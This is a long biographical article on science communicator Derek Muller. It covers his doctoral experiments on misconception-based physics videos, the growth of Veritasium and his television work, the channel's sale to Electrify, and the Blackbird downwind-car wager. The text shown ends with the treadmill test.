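# Derek Muller: from a doctorate in physics education to Veritasium

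## Engineering physics, a doctorate in Sydney and the experiment on misconceptions

Derek Muller (born 1982) is a Canadian-Australian science communicator. In 2011 he founded Veritasium, a YouTube channel that had 18 million subscribers by 2025. His earlier doctorate at the University of Sydney examined whether science videos teach people any physics, and the findings shaped his later videos.

### From Vancouver to Sydney

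Muller moved from Traralgon, Australia, to Vancouver as a toddler. He went to West Vancouver Secondary School and, according to the CV on Veritasium's *Education* page, finished in 2000 as the top student of 425. He then attended Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, on a full scholarship and graduated in 2004 with a BSc in engineering physics.

Muller wanted to make films. He told Queen's University in an alumni interview that engineering was "something of a backup plan", because he doubted that the film business rewarded merit and disliked the idea of an unstable living. On the side, he and his engineering housemates made more than 25 short films, featuring ninjas, yetis and vampires, and in his third year he produced a documentary about the history of the university's drama department.

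After Queen's, Muller went to Sydney to study film properly. Scientific American's *YouTube Science Star Derek Muller Confronts PFAS “Forever Chemicals”* (2025) recounts that this plan quickly failed because the national film school took only a handful of students per programme and he had no portfolio. He walked into the University of Sydney's physics department looking for tutoring work and stayed for a doctorate under Manjula Sharma, who studies how students learn physics. He asked to do the PhD jointly with Sydney College of the Arts and his supervisor agreed, but, as he said in The Brilliant's *Don't underestimate your audience*, the science took over and his PhD came from the school of physics alone.

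He finished his doctorate in 2008. He then ran the science department of a large tutoring company in Sydney until the end of 2010, when he cut his hours to make videos. Around 2012 he still taught school physics to groups of about a dozen, and he gave guest lectures on his research to teachers and science communicators.

### What students already believe

Physics education research uses experiments and interviews to study how people learn physics and why teaching often fails. Much of it concerns misconceptions, which are wrong ideas about the physical world that learners hold before they are taught.

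When someone throws a ball straight up, the only force on it after it leaves the hand (ignoring air resistance) is gravity, which is constant and points down. Many students believe that the throw also puts an upward force into the ball, and that this force travels with it, fades, balances gravity at the top and then becomes the weaker of the two. They assume that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. Everyday life encourages this, since a book on a table stops when you stop pushing it. But the assumption contradicts Newton's first law, under which an object keeps a constant velocity unless an unbalanced force acts on it, and the second, which relates force to *changes* in velocity.

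Muller and Sharma's *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations* describes a typical case in which a clear explanation fails to correct a misconception. A bright student with no physics background has to compare the forces on a book sliding down a rough ramp at constant speed. She answers that the force down the ramp must be greater than the friction, or the book wouldn't move, and rates her confidence at five out of seven. She then watches a seven-minute video that correctly explains this kind of situation. Afterwards she gives the same wrong answer and rates her confidence at six.

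Muller and Sharma think two things go wrong. The words and situations in the video are familiar, so a student believes she already knows the material, puts in little effort and doesn't notice that what she hears differs from what she thinks. Even if she takes in the correct idea, she tends to recall the older one later, which psychologists call proactive interference. Muller had experienced this after moving to Australia, where light switches turn on in the other direction and he kept starting the windscreen wipers when he meant to indicate. Minutes after watching, some students reported that the video had presented their own misconception.

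### Two opposite predictions

The obvious remedy is to include the misconception in the video alongside the correct idea. When Muller began, there were credible reasons to expect this to backfire.

They came from cognitive load theory, which Muller took up again in *What Everyone Gets Wrong About AI and Learning* (2025), a lecture on AI in education. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, and Muller, Lee and Sharma (2008) described three kinds in *Coherence or interest*. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, and a teacher can do little about it. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation. Germane load is the effort that builds understanding. Since working memory is small, a good lesson reduces extraneous load to leave room for germane load. Laboratory studies supported the coherence principle, a blunt rule that lessons should leave out everything inessential.

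By that rule, a misconception looks like clutter, or worse. It makes the video longer and adds diagrams of forces that don't exist. Textbook readers can flip back to check which version was true, but a video keeps playing. Students also hold different misconceptions, so some of the discussion will be irrelevant to any given viewer. Advanced students might do worst, because guidance that helps beginners sometimes hinders people who already know the subject.

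Research on conceptual change led to the opposite prediction. In 1982 George Posner and colleagues proposed that people replace an idea only once they become dissatisfied with it. On that view, a student must first notice that her idea conflicts with the correct one, and a video that never mentions the wrong idea gives her no reason to notice. There was also some evidence from print, where texts that stated a misconception and rejected it had generally worked better than texts that gave only the correct account.

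Both sides could agree that misconceptions add cognitive load, but they disagreed about whether it would be extraneous or germane. The way to find out was to show people the videos and test them.

### The four-video experiment

In *Saying the wrong thing* (2008), Muller, Bewes and colleagues did this with first-year physics students at the University of Sydney. The 678 participants came from three streams: Fundamentals, for students with little or no earlier physics; Regular, for those who had studied physics at school; and Advanced, for those who had excelled at it. They earned one mark towards an assignment for visiting a website, where they took a test, watched one randomly assigned video, and took the same test again.

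The test had 26 multiple-choice questions. Muller and colleagues took 25 from two standard inventories of misconceptions about motion and wrote one themselves. Every video stated the answers to 12 questions. The other 14 required students to apply the principles to new situations.

All four videos covered Newton's first two laws through the same three examples (a book pushed across a table, a juggling ball, a toy car on a ramp), and the researchers compared the scripts line by line to keep the correct physics identical. The treatment of the juggling ball gives a good idea of what differed:

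- The *Exposition* was a short lecture. A narrator explains that gravity alone acts on the ball in flight, so that it slows, stops for an instant and speeds up downwards.
- The *Extended Exposition* added interesting material that the test didn't cover. Here the narrator goes on to advise beginners that lighter balls won't fall any slower, but that scarves will, because of air resistance.
- The *Refutation* added the misconception. The same single narrator describes the imaginary upward force that fades as the ball rises, then says that no such force exists and that the mistake is to confuse velocity with force.
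- The *Dialogue* gave the misconception to a student, who offers it to a tutor as his own honest view. The tutor asks why, if the forces balance at the top, the ball doesn't just carry on as it is. The student tries air resistance, drops it and admits he must be missing something.

In terms of cognitive load, the Dialogue was the riskiest of these, because nobody tells the viewer that the student is wrong until the two speakers have argued the point through.

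| Video | Length (min:s) | Students analysed | Mean gain (out of 26) | Standard deviation of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 11:22 | 92 | 4.77 | 4.59 |
| Refutation | 9:33 | 86 | 4.41 | 4.01 |
| Extended Exposition | 11:22 | 95 | 2.41 | 3.72 |
| Exposition | 7:02 | 91 | 1.77 | 2.65 |

Students who watched either misconception video did better than those who watched either of the other two, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01 for each comparison). The median score rose from 8.5 to 16 in the Dialogue group and from 8 to 9 in the Exposition group.

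The effect size is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. For the Dialogue against the Exposition, the difference is 4.77 − 1.77 = 3.00 points, and the average of the two standard deviations is (4.59 + 2.65) / 2 = 3.62. The effect size is therefore 3.00 / 3.62 = 0.83, the figure that Muller and colleagues report. The same calculation for the Refutation gives 2.64 / 3.33 = 0.79, which also matches their figure.

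Those headline figures use the weakest video for comparison, which was also the shortest. Comparing the Dialogue with the Extended Exposition is a tougher test because both ran for exactly the same time. The same calculation then gives 2.36 / 4.16, or about 0.57, which is smaller than 0.83 but still a substantial effect for eleven minutes of video. Extra time can't account for all of the effect, because the Refutation outperformed the Extended Exposition despite being almost two minutes shorter.

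In the Dialogue group, the standard deviation was nearly as large as the mean gain, so many viewers must have learned little while others learned a great deal.

### How far the result goes

Muller and colleagues analysed results from 364 students, 54% of those who took part. They excluded 116 for not finishing the second test, 75 for watching more than one video (the browser's back button made that easy) and 57 for completing a test in under four minutes. They also excluded 30 who hadn't watched their video to the end, six who had skipped questions and 30 who had scored above 95% at the start and had almost no room to improve.

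Some of this is routine. But a student who gives up partway through a long video drops out after the random assignment, and if the longer videos drove away impatient students, those groups would be left with more motivated ones. The four groups ended up similar in size, with no significant difference in their first test scores, so a big distortion of this kind seems unlikely. However, a difference in motivation wouldn't show up in either check.

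The students also worked at home unsupervised, so they could ask a friend or leave the video playing without watching it. Muller and colleagues accepted this in order to test the videos under realistic conditions, which seems fair.

The timing of the second test is a bigger worry. Students took it straight after the video, so the experiment measured what they could do within minutes of watching. According to Muller and Sharma's account of proactive interference, old ideas return once attention moves elsewhere. If they are right, an immediate test is the most likely to overstate what students learn from any video. The results cannot show whether the Dialogue's advantage would shrink within weeks or whether its effect would last better than a lecture's.

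Among the Advanced students, the differences between videos were not statistically significant (p = 0.111). Their average scores followed the same pattern as the other students', and the lack of any harm is informative because the researchers had expected the concise lecture to suit this group best. Chris Mead's summary, also titled *Saying the wrong thing*, describes the misconception videos as equal or better in all three streams, which is right about the averages. But the experiment could not show much either way for Advanced students. The test statistics imply that there were only about 86 of them, a little over 20 per video, and the test was too easy for them, with a median score of 85% afterwards.

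With the four video groups combined, the median Fundamentals student finished on 23%, or six questions out of 26. The misconception videos helped these beginners significantly more than the Exposition did, but most of them still had a lot of mechanics to learn. Muller and colleagues describe such videos as one resource among several and no "standalone solution".

### The companion studies

The mechanics experiment was part of a larger project. Muller's thesis, *Designing Effective Multimedia for Physics Education* (2008), brings together several rounds of designing videos, testing them on students and redesigning them.

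An earlier experiment dealt with quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over. Muller, Sharma and colleagues (2007), in *Conceptual change through vicarious learning in an authentic physics setting*, showed second-year students either a dialogue or a plain exposition during a lecture. The dialogue group did better, with an effect size of 0.71. This result answers some of the complaints about the website, because the subject was different, the students were further along, and they watched in a lecture hall.

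*Saying the wrong thing* had inferred that the extra load was germane because scores went up, but nobody had measured the load. In *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change*, Muller, Sharma and Reimann (2008) ran two experiments with 272 students and asked them how much mental effort they had invested. Those who watched the dialogue reported more effort than those who watched the lecture, and they scored higher. Self-ratings are a crude measure, but the results were in the direction the theory predicts.

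Students' gains in confidence did not reflect how much they had learned. In the 2006 mechanics study, which used the same four kinds of video, Muller and Sharma found that average confidence rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale whichever video students had watched, even though the misconception groups had learned about twice as much as the others.

The astronomy study in *Coherence or interest* tested whether digressions hurt learning. Muller and colleagues gave 104 school and university students a video on the light of stars, either in a concise version or with over three minutes of extra material on black holes, colliding galaxies and dark matter. The students watched at home, and the two groups scored almost identically, so the extra material had no measurable effect on how well they learned the core material. This fits the mechanics results, where the Extended Exposition did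 about as well as the plain one and only including misconceptions made a real difference.

### "Clear" and "confusing"

Most people encounter a simpler version of this research. In Scientific American, Deni Ellis Béchard describes a thesis that compared two styles of video, a polished textbook explanation and a student stumbling over Newton's laws while a tutor corrects him. In this account, viewers who called the first style "clear" scored no better than before, while those who watched the "confusing" one improved significantly.

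Neither word comes from *Saying the wrong thing*, where Muller and colleagues mention interviews about the videos only as future work. The story dates back at least to March 2011, when Muller told it in *Khan Academy and the Effectiveness of Science Videos* (2011), an early Veritasium video. He had interviewed some of the students, and those who saw the plain explanation mostly called it clear, concise and easy to understand, while those who saw the dialogue mostly called it confusing. According to a transcript on the subtitling site VoiceTube, he said the average test score out of 26 was 6.0 before the plain video and 6.3 after it, compared with 11 after the dialogue. THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015) retold the story but put the dialogue score at almost 12.

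These can't be the overall figures from the four-video experiment, where Exposition viewers gained an average of 1.77 points, not 0.3. Muller also said in the video that dialogue viewers rated their mental effort a whole point higher, but the four-video experiment had no effort ratings. The figures most likely come from the 272-student study, which included both effort ratings and interviews. A starting score of six would also fit a sample made up mainly of beginners.

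The retelling in Scientific American has some basis, but it makes two mistakes. It implies that the students who said "clear" were the same ones who failed to improve, but Muller interviewed only some of the students, and the averages covered whole groups. It also implies that viewers of the plain video learned nothing, but in the largest experiment those 91 students gained an average of 1.77 points, with a standard error of about 0.28. That was a small gain for seven minutes of viewing, but it was more than six standard errors above zero.

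A more consequential omission is the Refutation, a video in which a single narrator named the wrong idea and explained what was wrong with it. It had no struggling student, yet it did nearly as well as the Dialogue (4.41 points against 4.77). Leaving it out makes discomfort sound like the finding, as when Muller told the magazine that "some level of discomfort seems to be essential." Viewers of the Refutation may also have felt uncomfortable, but the experiment didn't measure that. Both videos stated the misconception and corrected it. On this evidence, a teacher should bring up the mistake but has no particular reason to aim for confusion. Similarly, Muller's own practical rule in the 2011 video was to start with the misconceptions, as he did in the street interviews of his early videos.

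### Teaching by refutation more widely

Researchers have studied this method longest in print. Muller and colleagues drew on a 1993 review by Barbara Guzzetti and others, which found that texts designed to conflict with readers' beliefs generally taught more than other texts, though not in every study. They also cited a 2003 experiment in which elementary school pupils learned much more about energy when their normal lessons were accompanied by a refutation text rather than an ordinary one.

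The method can backfire. In a 1997 study, Guzzetti and others followed students closely and found that some saw support for their misconceptions in texts meant to refute them, either because the refutation was too indirect or because the students lacked the reading skills to follow it. Similarly, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer found in 2022 that physics explainer videos that presented a common misconception as the explanation could leave viewers with an "illusion of understanding", convinced that they understood the topic and needed no further teaching.

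## Founding Veritasium and working in television

At the end of 2010, Muller was head of science at Matrix Education, a tutoring company in Sydney. According to his CV on the Veritasium site, he managed 20 teachers and 12 tutors in a department with more than 800 enrolments. He enjoyed the job, but it was another safe choice, and he told Scientific American that "so much of my life had been about back-up plans." In *An element of truth* (2024), a University of Sydney alumni profile, he said he had been "too terrified" to try filmmaking.

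Muller probably moved to YouTube more gradually than he sometimes makes it sound. In the alumni profile, he "gave it all up" for YouTube and his friends thought he was "nuts". But Scientific American reports that he kept tutoring for 15 hours a week to pay his bills, and his CV lists him as head of science until 2012 and as a teacher until 2013.

Muller chose YouTube partly for the money. The company gave creators 55% of the advertising revenue from their videos, and he had a local example in the comedian Natalie Tran, whose channel had passed a million subscribers and earned her a six-figure income. He could also publish videos without anyone commissioning him, whereas a television career would have depended on it. He later told pupils at Eton College that he liked to "control his own destiny" and thought YouTube "more meritocratic than the media industry".

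### The name and the first plan

"Veritasium" combines *veritas*, Latin for truth, with the "-ium" ending of many chemical elements, and means "an element of truth". The logo looks like a square from the periodic table and carries the number 42.0, a reference to the answer to everything in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Creator Handbook's *Inside Veritasium* gives 21 July 2010 as the date the channel was created, but Muller posted his first video in early 2011.

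Muller planned to start with the atom and have each video lead to the next, reaching PhD-level physics after several years. This failed because beginners didn't look for science videos, and the people who did already knew the basics. "I was pitching to an audience that didn't exist," he told The Brilliant. After Henry Reich's channel MinutePhysics became popular in 2011, Muller decided to make videos for people like himself, who already liked science and wanted more of it. He chose topics that people commonly misunderstand, which suited his doctoral work and solved the audience problem, since even well-informed viewers can be wrong about them.

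Muller usually worked alone. In *Meet Derek Muller*, a 2012 interview in Scientific American, he described getting home to find the sound missing or the shot out of focus because he had been in front of the camera instead of behind it. Interviews, which became his trademark, were the hardest to film without help.

### The falling Slinky

In his street interviews, Muller asks passers-by a science question on camera and draws out their reasoning before giving the answer. In the best-known early example, he asks about a Slinky, a toy spring, held by the top so that it hangs at full stretch. People have to predict whether the top or the bottom will fall first when the top is released, or whether both ends will fall together.

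Muller built this up in stages, starting in September 2011, when he filmed a demonstration with Rod Cross, a physicist at the University of Sydney, and published the question and the answer as separate videos. The astronomy writer Phil Plait posted the two in order in *Slinky drop physics* and asked his readers to choose an answer before watching the second. Muller explains in *How Does A Slinky Fall?* that he interviewed the public some months after the first film for the ABC television programme *Catalyst*, so this model of the Veritasium street interview was shot for a broadcaster.

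The people he asked expected the Slinky simply to fall. Footage at 300 frames a second shows that the bottom end hangs in mid-air while the top collapses towards it, and starts to fall only when the rest of the spring reaches it.

Before the drop, gravity pulls the lowest coil down and the stretched spring above pulls it up with equal force. Letting go at first removes only the hand's upward force on the top coil. The tension in a spring depends on how far it is stretched, and the stretch near the bottom has not changed yet. The forces on the lowest coil still balance, so by Newton's first law it stays at rest. Meanwhile, gravity and the spring below pull the top coils down, and they slam into the coils beneath them one after another. This collapse travels down the Slinky as a wave.

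Cross and Wheatland (2012), in *Modeling a falling slinky*, calculated how long the wave takes. If the Slinky has mass *m* and spring constant *k* (its stiffness), and a fraction *ξ* of its mass is in coils that hang apart rather than touching, the bottom stays still for

*t* = √(*mξ*³ / 3*k*).

Their typical Slinky has a mass of 0.2 kg, a spring constant of 0.84 newtons per metre and 90% of its mass in separated coils. These values give a collapse time of √(0.2 × 0.729 / 2.52), or about 0.24 seconds. Real Slinkys take around 0.3 seconds.

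The strength of gravity doesn't appear in the formula. In Inside Science's *Secrets of the ‘Levitating’ Slinky* (2011), the physicist Shimon Kolkowitz explained why. A hanging Slinky stretches less on the Moon, so it has less distance to collapse, but its coils also pull together more gently, and the two effects cancel.

The Slinky's centre of mass still falls at the normal rate from the moment of release, dropping about 28 cm in 0.24 seconds. Because the bottom doesn't move during that time, the top has to fall faster than the centre of mass. Cross and Wheatland's example hangs a metre long and collapses to 6 cm, so its top falls about 94 cm in those 0.24 seconds, more than three times as far as a dropped stone.

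Muller then asked a harder question, whether a tennis ball hung from the bottom of the Slinky would hover too or drag the Slinky down. The ball also stays put until the collapse reaches it, because until then the spring's pull still balances its weight. This is a good follow-up because a viewer who has only memorised the first result may well get it wrong.

In the first film Cross explained that the bottom of the spring can't respond until a signal from the release has travelled down to it. This is correct and easy to remember, but it can hide the balance of forces. In *The Miracle Of The Levitating Slinky* (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2012), Robert Krulwich repeats the signal explanation and calls the effect "deeply mysterious", but never mentions that tension was holding the bottom up all along.

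Inside Science reported that a spate of web videos had prompted several physicists to study the collapse. One was Bill Unruh, a black-hole theorist in Vancouver, who heard colleagues discussing one of the videos and worked out that the collapse forms a shock wave. Cross and Wheatland improved on an older model in which each coil closed instantly. Their own high-speed film showed two neighbouring coils taking about a tenth of a second to close.

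### What carried over from the doctorate

The Slinky films present the wrong idea first and then correct it, as do the Refutation and the Dialogue, the two videos that worked best in Muller's 2008 experiment. As in the Dialogue, viewers hear the wrong idea from someone who believes it.

Muller also asked for a prediction, a step the experiment hadn't tested. He told Scientific American that a class that watches a demonstration without first predicting the result learns about as much as a class that never saw it. The slow-motion footage then shows the correct answer, whereas the tutor in the Dialogue had to argue the student out of his belief.

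Unlike in his doctoral research, Muller didn't test viewers before and after the Slinky film, and he had no other version to compare it with. The view count shows only that people clicked, though Scientific American writes that the clicks affirmed his hypothesis that discomfort goes with learning.

The audience also differed, since YouTube viewers choose to watch, while the Sydney students watched for course credit. When someone asked Muller after his 2025 lecture whether people self-select for this kind of entertainment, he said "100%, yes". A test of his viewers would therefore provide little evidence about people who never look for science videos. He was fairly modest about what the videos could do, calling his job a mixture of educator, magician and comedian and saying that the tedious practice had to happen elsewhere.

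### "Why Do You Make People Look Stupid?"

The student in the Dialogue was a scripted character, but the passers-by were real people whose mistakes were public. Some viewers found this cruel and called Muller "condescending" and "pretentious" in the comments.

He replied in "Why Do You Make People Look Stupid?", which What's On Disney Plus dates to 17 March 2012. Muller plays both himself and YouTube, who sits across a café table in a white YouTube T-shirt and reflective aviator glasses. YouTube shows clips of people floundering, quotes the comments and asks why Muller's face lights up "with glee" at every misconception. Muller treats the complaint like any other mistaken belief, stating it in full before correcting it. He answers that people learn better when they confront their own misconceptions. Nigel Kuan, a physics teacher who has worked on several Veritasium videos, thinks this one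 best represents Muller's teaching style and recommends the channel to newer teachers.

This defence is incomplete because it explains what viewers gain from hearing a wrong answer but doesn't address the embarrassment to the person who gives it. Muller could also have described the common mistake himself, as the narrator of the Refutation did.

A better defence is that some interviewees work out the answer. In one clip that Muller showed in a 2025 lecture, he asks two men how long the Earth takes to go round the Sun, and one of them says a day, "obviously". After they have moved on to other questions, Muller notices the man thinking and keeps quiet, and the man says that it must be a year. Muller had introduced some of the clips as failures of the education system, but by the end of the lecture he wanted to be "a little bit more generous", since most people never need to know what water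 is made of.

### The TEDxSydney talk

In May 2012 Muller presented his thesis to a general audience at TEDxSydney, which lists the talk as *The key to effective educational science videos*. According to *English Transcription Sample*, a transcript of the talk, he begins much as he would in the street, with a question from his test. A basketball player takes a free throw, and the audience has to say which forces act on the ball after it leaves his hand. Most people choose an upward force that decreases, the same misconception as in the juggling-ball example.

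He then retold the story from his 2011 video, in which a "clear" lecture barely raised scores and a "confusing" dialogue nearly doubled them. This time he drew the stronger conclusion that a clear expository summary is "worse than no instruction at all", and said he meant it "very seriously".

His figures don't show that. The average score rose slightly after the lecture, and he didn't describe a group that went without a video. His argument rested on the students' confidence, which rose by about a point even though they had learned almost nothing. Someone who has become surer of a wrong idea may well be harder to teach afterwards, but he didn't test this.

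By then he had made nearly 100 films, with over 4.5 million views in total. He closed with the rule from his 2011 video, which was to start with the misconceptions.

### From *Catalyst* to *Uranium*

Muller still hoped for a career in television. In the 2012 Scientific American interview, he said he wanted to make documentaries and longer work for TV and festivals. He was interviewed because his short film about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had won the Cyberscreen Science Film Festival by a wide margin. Veritasium had nearly 30,000 subscribers at the time.

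He had already started at *Catalyst*, the ABC's science magazine programme. Some biographies give 2008 as his starting year, but his CV and *Derek Muller*, a profile by the scientific honour society Sigma Xi, give 2011. The earlier date seems to come from an ABC staff page, and he had not finished his doctorate in early 2008. He researched, wrote, presented and produced segments, and in 2013 he was one of three hosts of the six-part *Catalyst on the Road*. The ABC broadcast the Slinky segment on 19 April 2012, according to Scootle (2012), an Australian library of teaching material.

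From 2012 to 2013, according to his CV, Muller researched and presented "The Why Guy", a segment on Network Ten's morning programme *Breakfast*. In 2014 he appeared as an engineering expert in the History 2 series *Ancient Impossible*, with segments on Egypt, monuments and ancient technology.

His largest television project was *Uranium – Twisting the Dragon's Tail* (2015), a series of three hour-long episodes by the Australian company Genepool Productions. The series follows uranium from its origin in an exploding star to its uses in weapons, power stations and medicine. According to his CV, written before the broadcast, he was to research, write and host it.

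Muller tells much of this story by going to the places involved. In Cascade PBS's *Uranium Twisting the Dragons Tail*, he sets out from the Czech Republic, where mines supplied the ore in which Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium. Gemma Tarlach's preview for Discover magazine, *The Element That Shaped Our World*, mentions a uranium mine and Pripyat, the Ukrainian town left empty by the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. A photograph with her article shows him at the Titan Missile Museum in Arizona, which preserves a Cold War nuclear missile site. Uranium suited a presenter interested in mixed feelings about science, because the same physics underlies nuclear weapons, nuclear power and radiation treatment for cancer.

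PBS showed *Uranium* in the United States from late July 2015, and public stations in several other countries carried it that summer. In 2016 it won the Eureka Prize for Science Journalism, one of the Australian Museum's annual science awards.

### Later programmes and the limits of broadcasting

Muller's biography on the Veritasium site, *An element of truth…*, also lists *Digits* among the documentaries he hosted. Channel Hopper's *Derek Muller* describes what appears to be the same programme, in which insiders recount the internet's past and present. They include Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, and Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about mass surveillance. In August 2018 Muller presented *Vitamania*, another Genepool film, about what vitamins do and whether people need supplements.

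In 2017, between *Uranium* and *Vitamania*, Muller was a correspondent on *Bill Nye Saves the World*, a Netflix series hosted by the American science presenter Bill Nye. Muller told The Brilliant that the programme underestimated its viewers. He felt that the team was "unnecessarily walking on eggshells around the audience" and that the producers never wanted to venture into unknown territory.

By 2025 he had turned this into a general view of broadcasting. After his lecture that year he said that on a channel like Canada's CBC or Australia's ABC he could never go into the depth he can online. He imagined putting a derivative (the calculus notation for a rate of change) on screen and being told to replace it with an analogy to skiing. His economic explanation is plausible. A national broadcaster has to hold a general audience in one country, while a YouTube channel can draw on the whole world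 for the small share of people who want the calculus.

Muller told The Brilliant that he was "not against" returning to television, but that he didn't want to see his ideas and creative control "diluted".

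## From one presenter to a company

Veritasium passed one million subscribers in 2013 and 10 million in 2021, according to Scientific American. It had 18 million by May 2025 and over 21.5 million by December 2026, with about 4.8 billion views. In that time its videos grew from a few minutes to half an hour or more. Muller, who used to do nearly every job himself, now has a team of more than 30 and owns a minority stake in the business.

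### Why the videos got longer

In 2012 YouTube began to reward videos for watch time as well as clicks. A three-minute clip can be watched for at most three minutes per viewing, while a half-hour film averages five even if the typical viewer leaves after five minutes. Scientific American reports that the change encouraged Muller to make longer videos, with several demonstrations, expert guests and a mystery that he resolved slowly.

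The incentive is probably only part of the explanation. Muller was already saying in 2012 that he wanted to make documentaries, so YouTube had started paying for something he wanted to do anyway.

Longer films also take more work, and Muller was slow to hire anyone. Tubefilter's *For almost a decade, Veritasium was a one-man show* (2026) says that he distrusted advertising income and kept his costs as low as he could, doing the research, writing, filming, editing and "crappy animations" himself. His early earnings gave him some reason to be careful. Summify's *The Future of Veritasium* (2025), a machine-made summary of one of his videos, puts them at $840 in the first year and $12,000 in the second.

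He had a small team by 2021, but still worked many evenings when he should have been putting his children to bed. His fiancée told him it couldn't go on.

### The sale to Electrify

Electrify Video Partners, a London company founded in 2021, buys stakes in established YouTube channels. Two of its three founders had worked at the private equity firm KKR. According to Tubefilter (2023), Electrify usually buys around 50% of a channel and aims to "at least treble the revenue and profit". Axios (2023) reported that another private equity firm, Capital D, had invested $85 million in Electrify.

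In April 2023 Electrify announced a majority investment in Veritasium, which then had over 13 million subscribers. Muller kept a share of the channel and became a shareholder in Electrify. The price is not public. *Creator funding firm Electrify invests in education YouTube channel Veritasium* (Gutelle, 2023) reported that the money would go towards better production and Snatoms, Muller's kit of magnetic atoms for building molecules. His two main producers, Petr Lebedev and Emily Zhang, stayed on.

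Electrify took over hiring, logistics, compliance and taxes, and promised Muller shorter hours. The cash also made him less dependent on YouTube at a time when AI and Shorts, YouTube's format for very short videos, made the platform's future hard to predict.

Production costs have since quadrupled, and most of the extra money pays for staff. Scientific American reported a staff of nearly 20 in May 2025, and by December Muller put the number at more than 30. Writer-directors now lead their own films, and some of them present. Casper Mebius, who arrived as an intern in 2023 and now writes, directs and produces, remembers Muller listening to him for 40 minutes without interrupting at their first meeting. He says Muller tends to listen for a long time in meetings and then make one comment that addresses the central problem.

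The company has also expanded into tabletop games. Net Influencer's *YouTube Science Channel ‘Veritasium’ Expands Into Tabletop Gaming With Kickstarter Launch* describes a trivia game from November 2025 in which players bet on how confident they are in their answers. The rule suits Muller's doctoral research, which found that confidence was a poor guide to what students had learned.

### "Am I retiring?"

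During 2025 viewers noticed that Muller was appearing less often, and some worried that a new owner was cutting costs. In *The Future of Veritasium*, a video uploaded on 24 December, Muller (2025) told them about the Electrify deal and said he wasn't retiring, though he expected to at some point. He would be on screen less, and some videos wouldn't feature him at all, even if he was guiding them in the background. He wanted more time for his family, reading and other projects.

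Webby Awards' *Veritasium* (2026) credits Muller as "Founder" and Mebius as "Editorial Lead". In 2026 the team started InGenius, a channel about global systems and how the world works. Electrify lists 100,000 subscribers for InGenius and 21.3 million for Veritasium.

### The argument over investor ownership

The most serious complaint about the sale is that Muller took so long to tell his viewers. The Money Trails' *How Private Equity Turns Your Favorite Channels Into Slop* notes that he sold the majority of the channel in April 2023 and didn't tell subscribers until Christmas Eve 2025. Electrify announced the sale and the trade press covered it within weeks, so it was never a secret, but few viewers read the trade press. By July 2025, they could have heard about it from someone else. The Daily Dot's *Is the YouTube channel you’re watching right now owned by private equity?* (2025) covered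 a video by the economics channel Micro that named Veritasium among the investor-owned channels.

No rule required Muller to disclose the sale, as Net Influencer notes, but he asks his audience to trust the channel and should have told them sooner. Even in the announcement, he understated the sale by saying that Electrify would "buy some of the business" when it was buying most of it.

Critics also argue that investors want a channel that can survive without its founder, because one person's illness or resignation could wipe out the value of what they bought. On this view, Veritasium's new hosts protect the investment. There is some support for this on Electrify's website, where the company offers to help creators "step back" and to "remove bottlenecks to business growth". But Muller also wanted to step back, so his absence from the screen doesn't show that anyone pushed him out.

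Muller responded to fears about quality by saying that viewers could judge Electrify by nearly three years of work. In that time Veritasium had made its three most-watched videos, gained 50% more subscribers and, in the previous four months, set a record for watch time.

After the deal, the channel gained subscribers only somewhat faster in absolute terms, and more slowly as a percentage. It had 9.5 million subscribers in mid-2021, according to ScienceAlert, so it was gaining about two million a year before the deal. The later 50% rise, from 13 million over 32 months, comes to about 2.4 million a year.

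These numbers don't measure the videos' accuracy, so it is more useful to look at how the channel handled particular films, including one from before the sale and one from after.

### The $10,000 wager

In spring 2021 Muller drove Blackbird, a land yacht with a large propeller and no motor or battery, across a dry lake bed in California. Veritasium's *Risking My Life To Settle A Physics Debate* presented the claim that it can sustain a speed faster than the wind while travelling directly downwind. Sailing boats can get downwind faster than the wind by zigzagging, but Blackbird goes straight. On Muller's run it reached 27.7 mph in a 10 mph tailwind. Rick Cavallaro, a former aerospace engineer, had built it with a team from San Jose State University in 2010, and that year it reached 2.8 times the speed of the wind.

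Less than a week after the video came out, Alexander Kusenko, a physics professor at UCLA, emailed to say that the car could not outrun the wind without breaking the laws of physics. The objection seems plausible because once the car matches the wind's speed, the air is still relative to the car, leaving no tailwind to push it. Kusenko thought that gusts had sped the car up and that it briefly coasted faster than the air when they died away. Muller suggested a $10,000 bet, never imagining that Kusenko would accept, but he did. Bill Nye, Neil deGrasse Tyson and the physicist Sean Carroll witnessed the signing.

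Science Buddies explains that the wind pushes the car's body, which makes the wheels roll. The wheels turn the propeller, which blows air backwards like a fan. Many people assume the reverse, that the wind turns the propeller and the propeller drives the wheels.

A short calculation shows why this can work above wind speed. Suppose the car moves at speed *v* over the ground in a wind of speed *w*. Driving the propeller puts a drag force *F* on the wheels, so they supply power *Fv*. The propeller moves through the air at only *v* − *w*. If it converts a fraction *η* of the power into useful thrust *T*, then

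*T*(*v* − *w*) = *ηFv*, so *T* = *ηF* × *v*/(*v* − *w*).

The ground goes past faster than the air does, so the thrust can be larger than the drag. On Muller's run, *v*/(*v* − *w*) was 27.7/17.7, or about 1.56. If air resistance on the body is ignored, the propeller had to be only about 64% efficient to keep the car at that speed. In still air the ratio is 1, and any real car slows down. Blackbird takes its energy from the wind, which the propeller slows relative to the ground, so it is not a perpetual motion machine.

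Kusenko also objected that the theory gives an infinite force when the car exactly matches the wind, because *v* − *w* is then zero. In Vice's *Science YouTuber Wins $10,000 Bet With Physicist*, Muller compares this to a lever with one arm of zero length, which could in theory lift any weight. The comparison is fair for an ideal machine, but a real propeller uses power to accelerate air even when the car isn't moving through it, so the thrust stays finite.

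Muller sent Kusenko data showing that the car had accelerated over two minutes, which sporadic gusts couldn't explain. He also asked Xyla Foxlin, a YouTuber who builds machines, to make a small version to run on a treadmill. In a room with still air, a belt running backwards is equivalent to a road with a steady tailwind at the belt's speed. A cart that stays in place in the room is therefore moving at wind speed, and one that moves forward is going faster than the wind. After Foxlin fixed some design flaws, her cart consistently moved forward.

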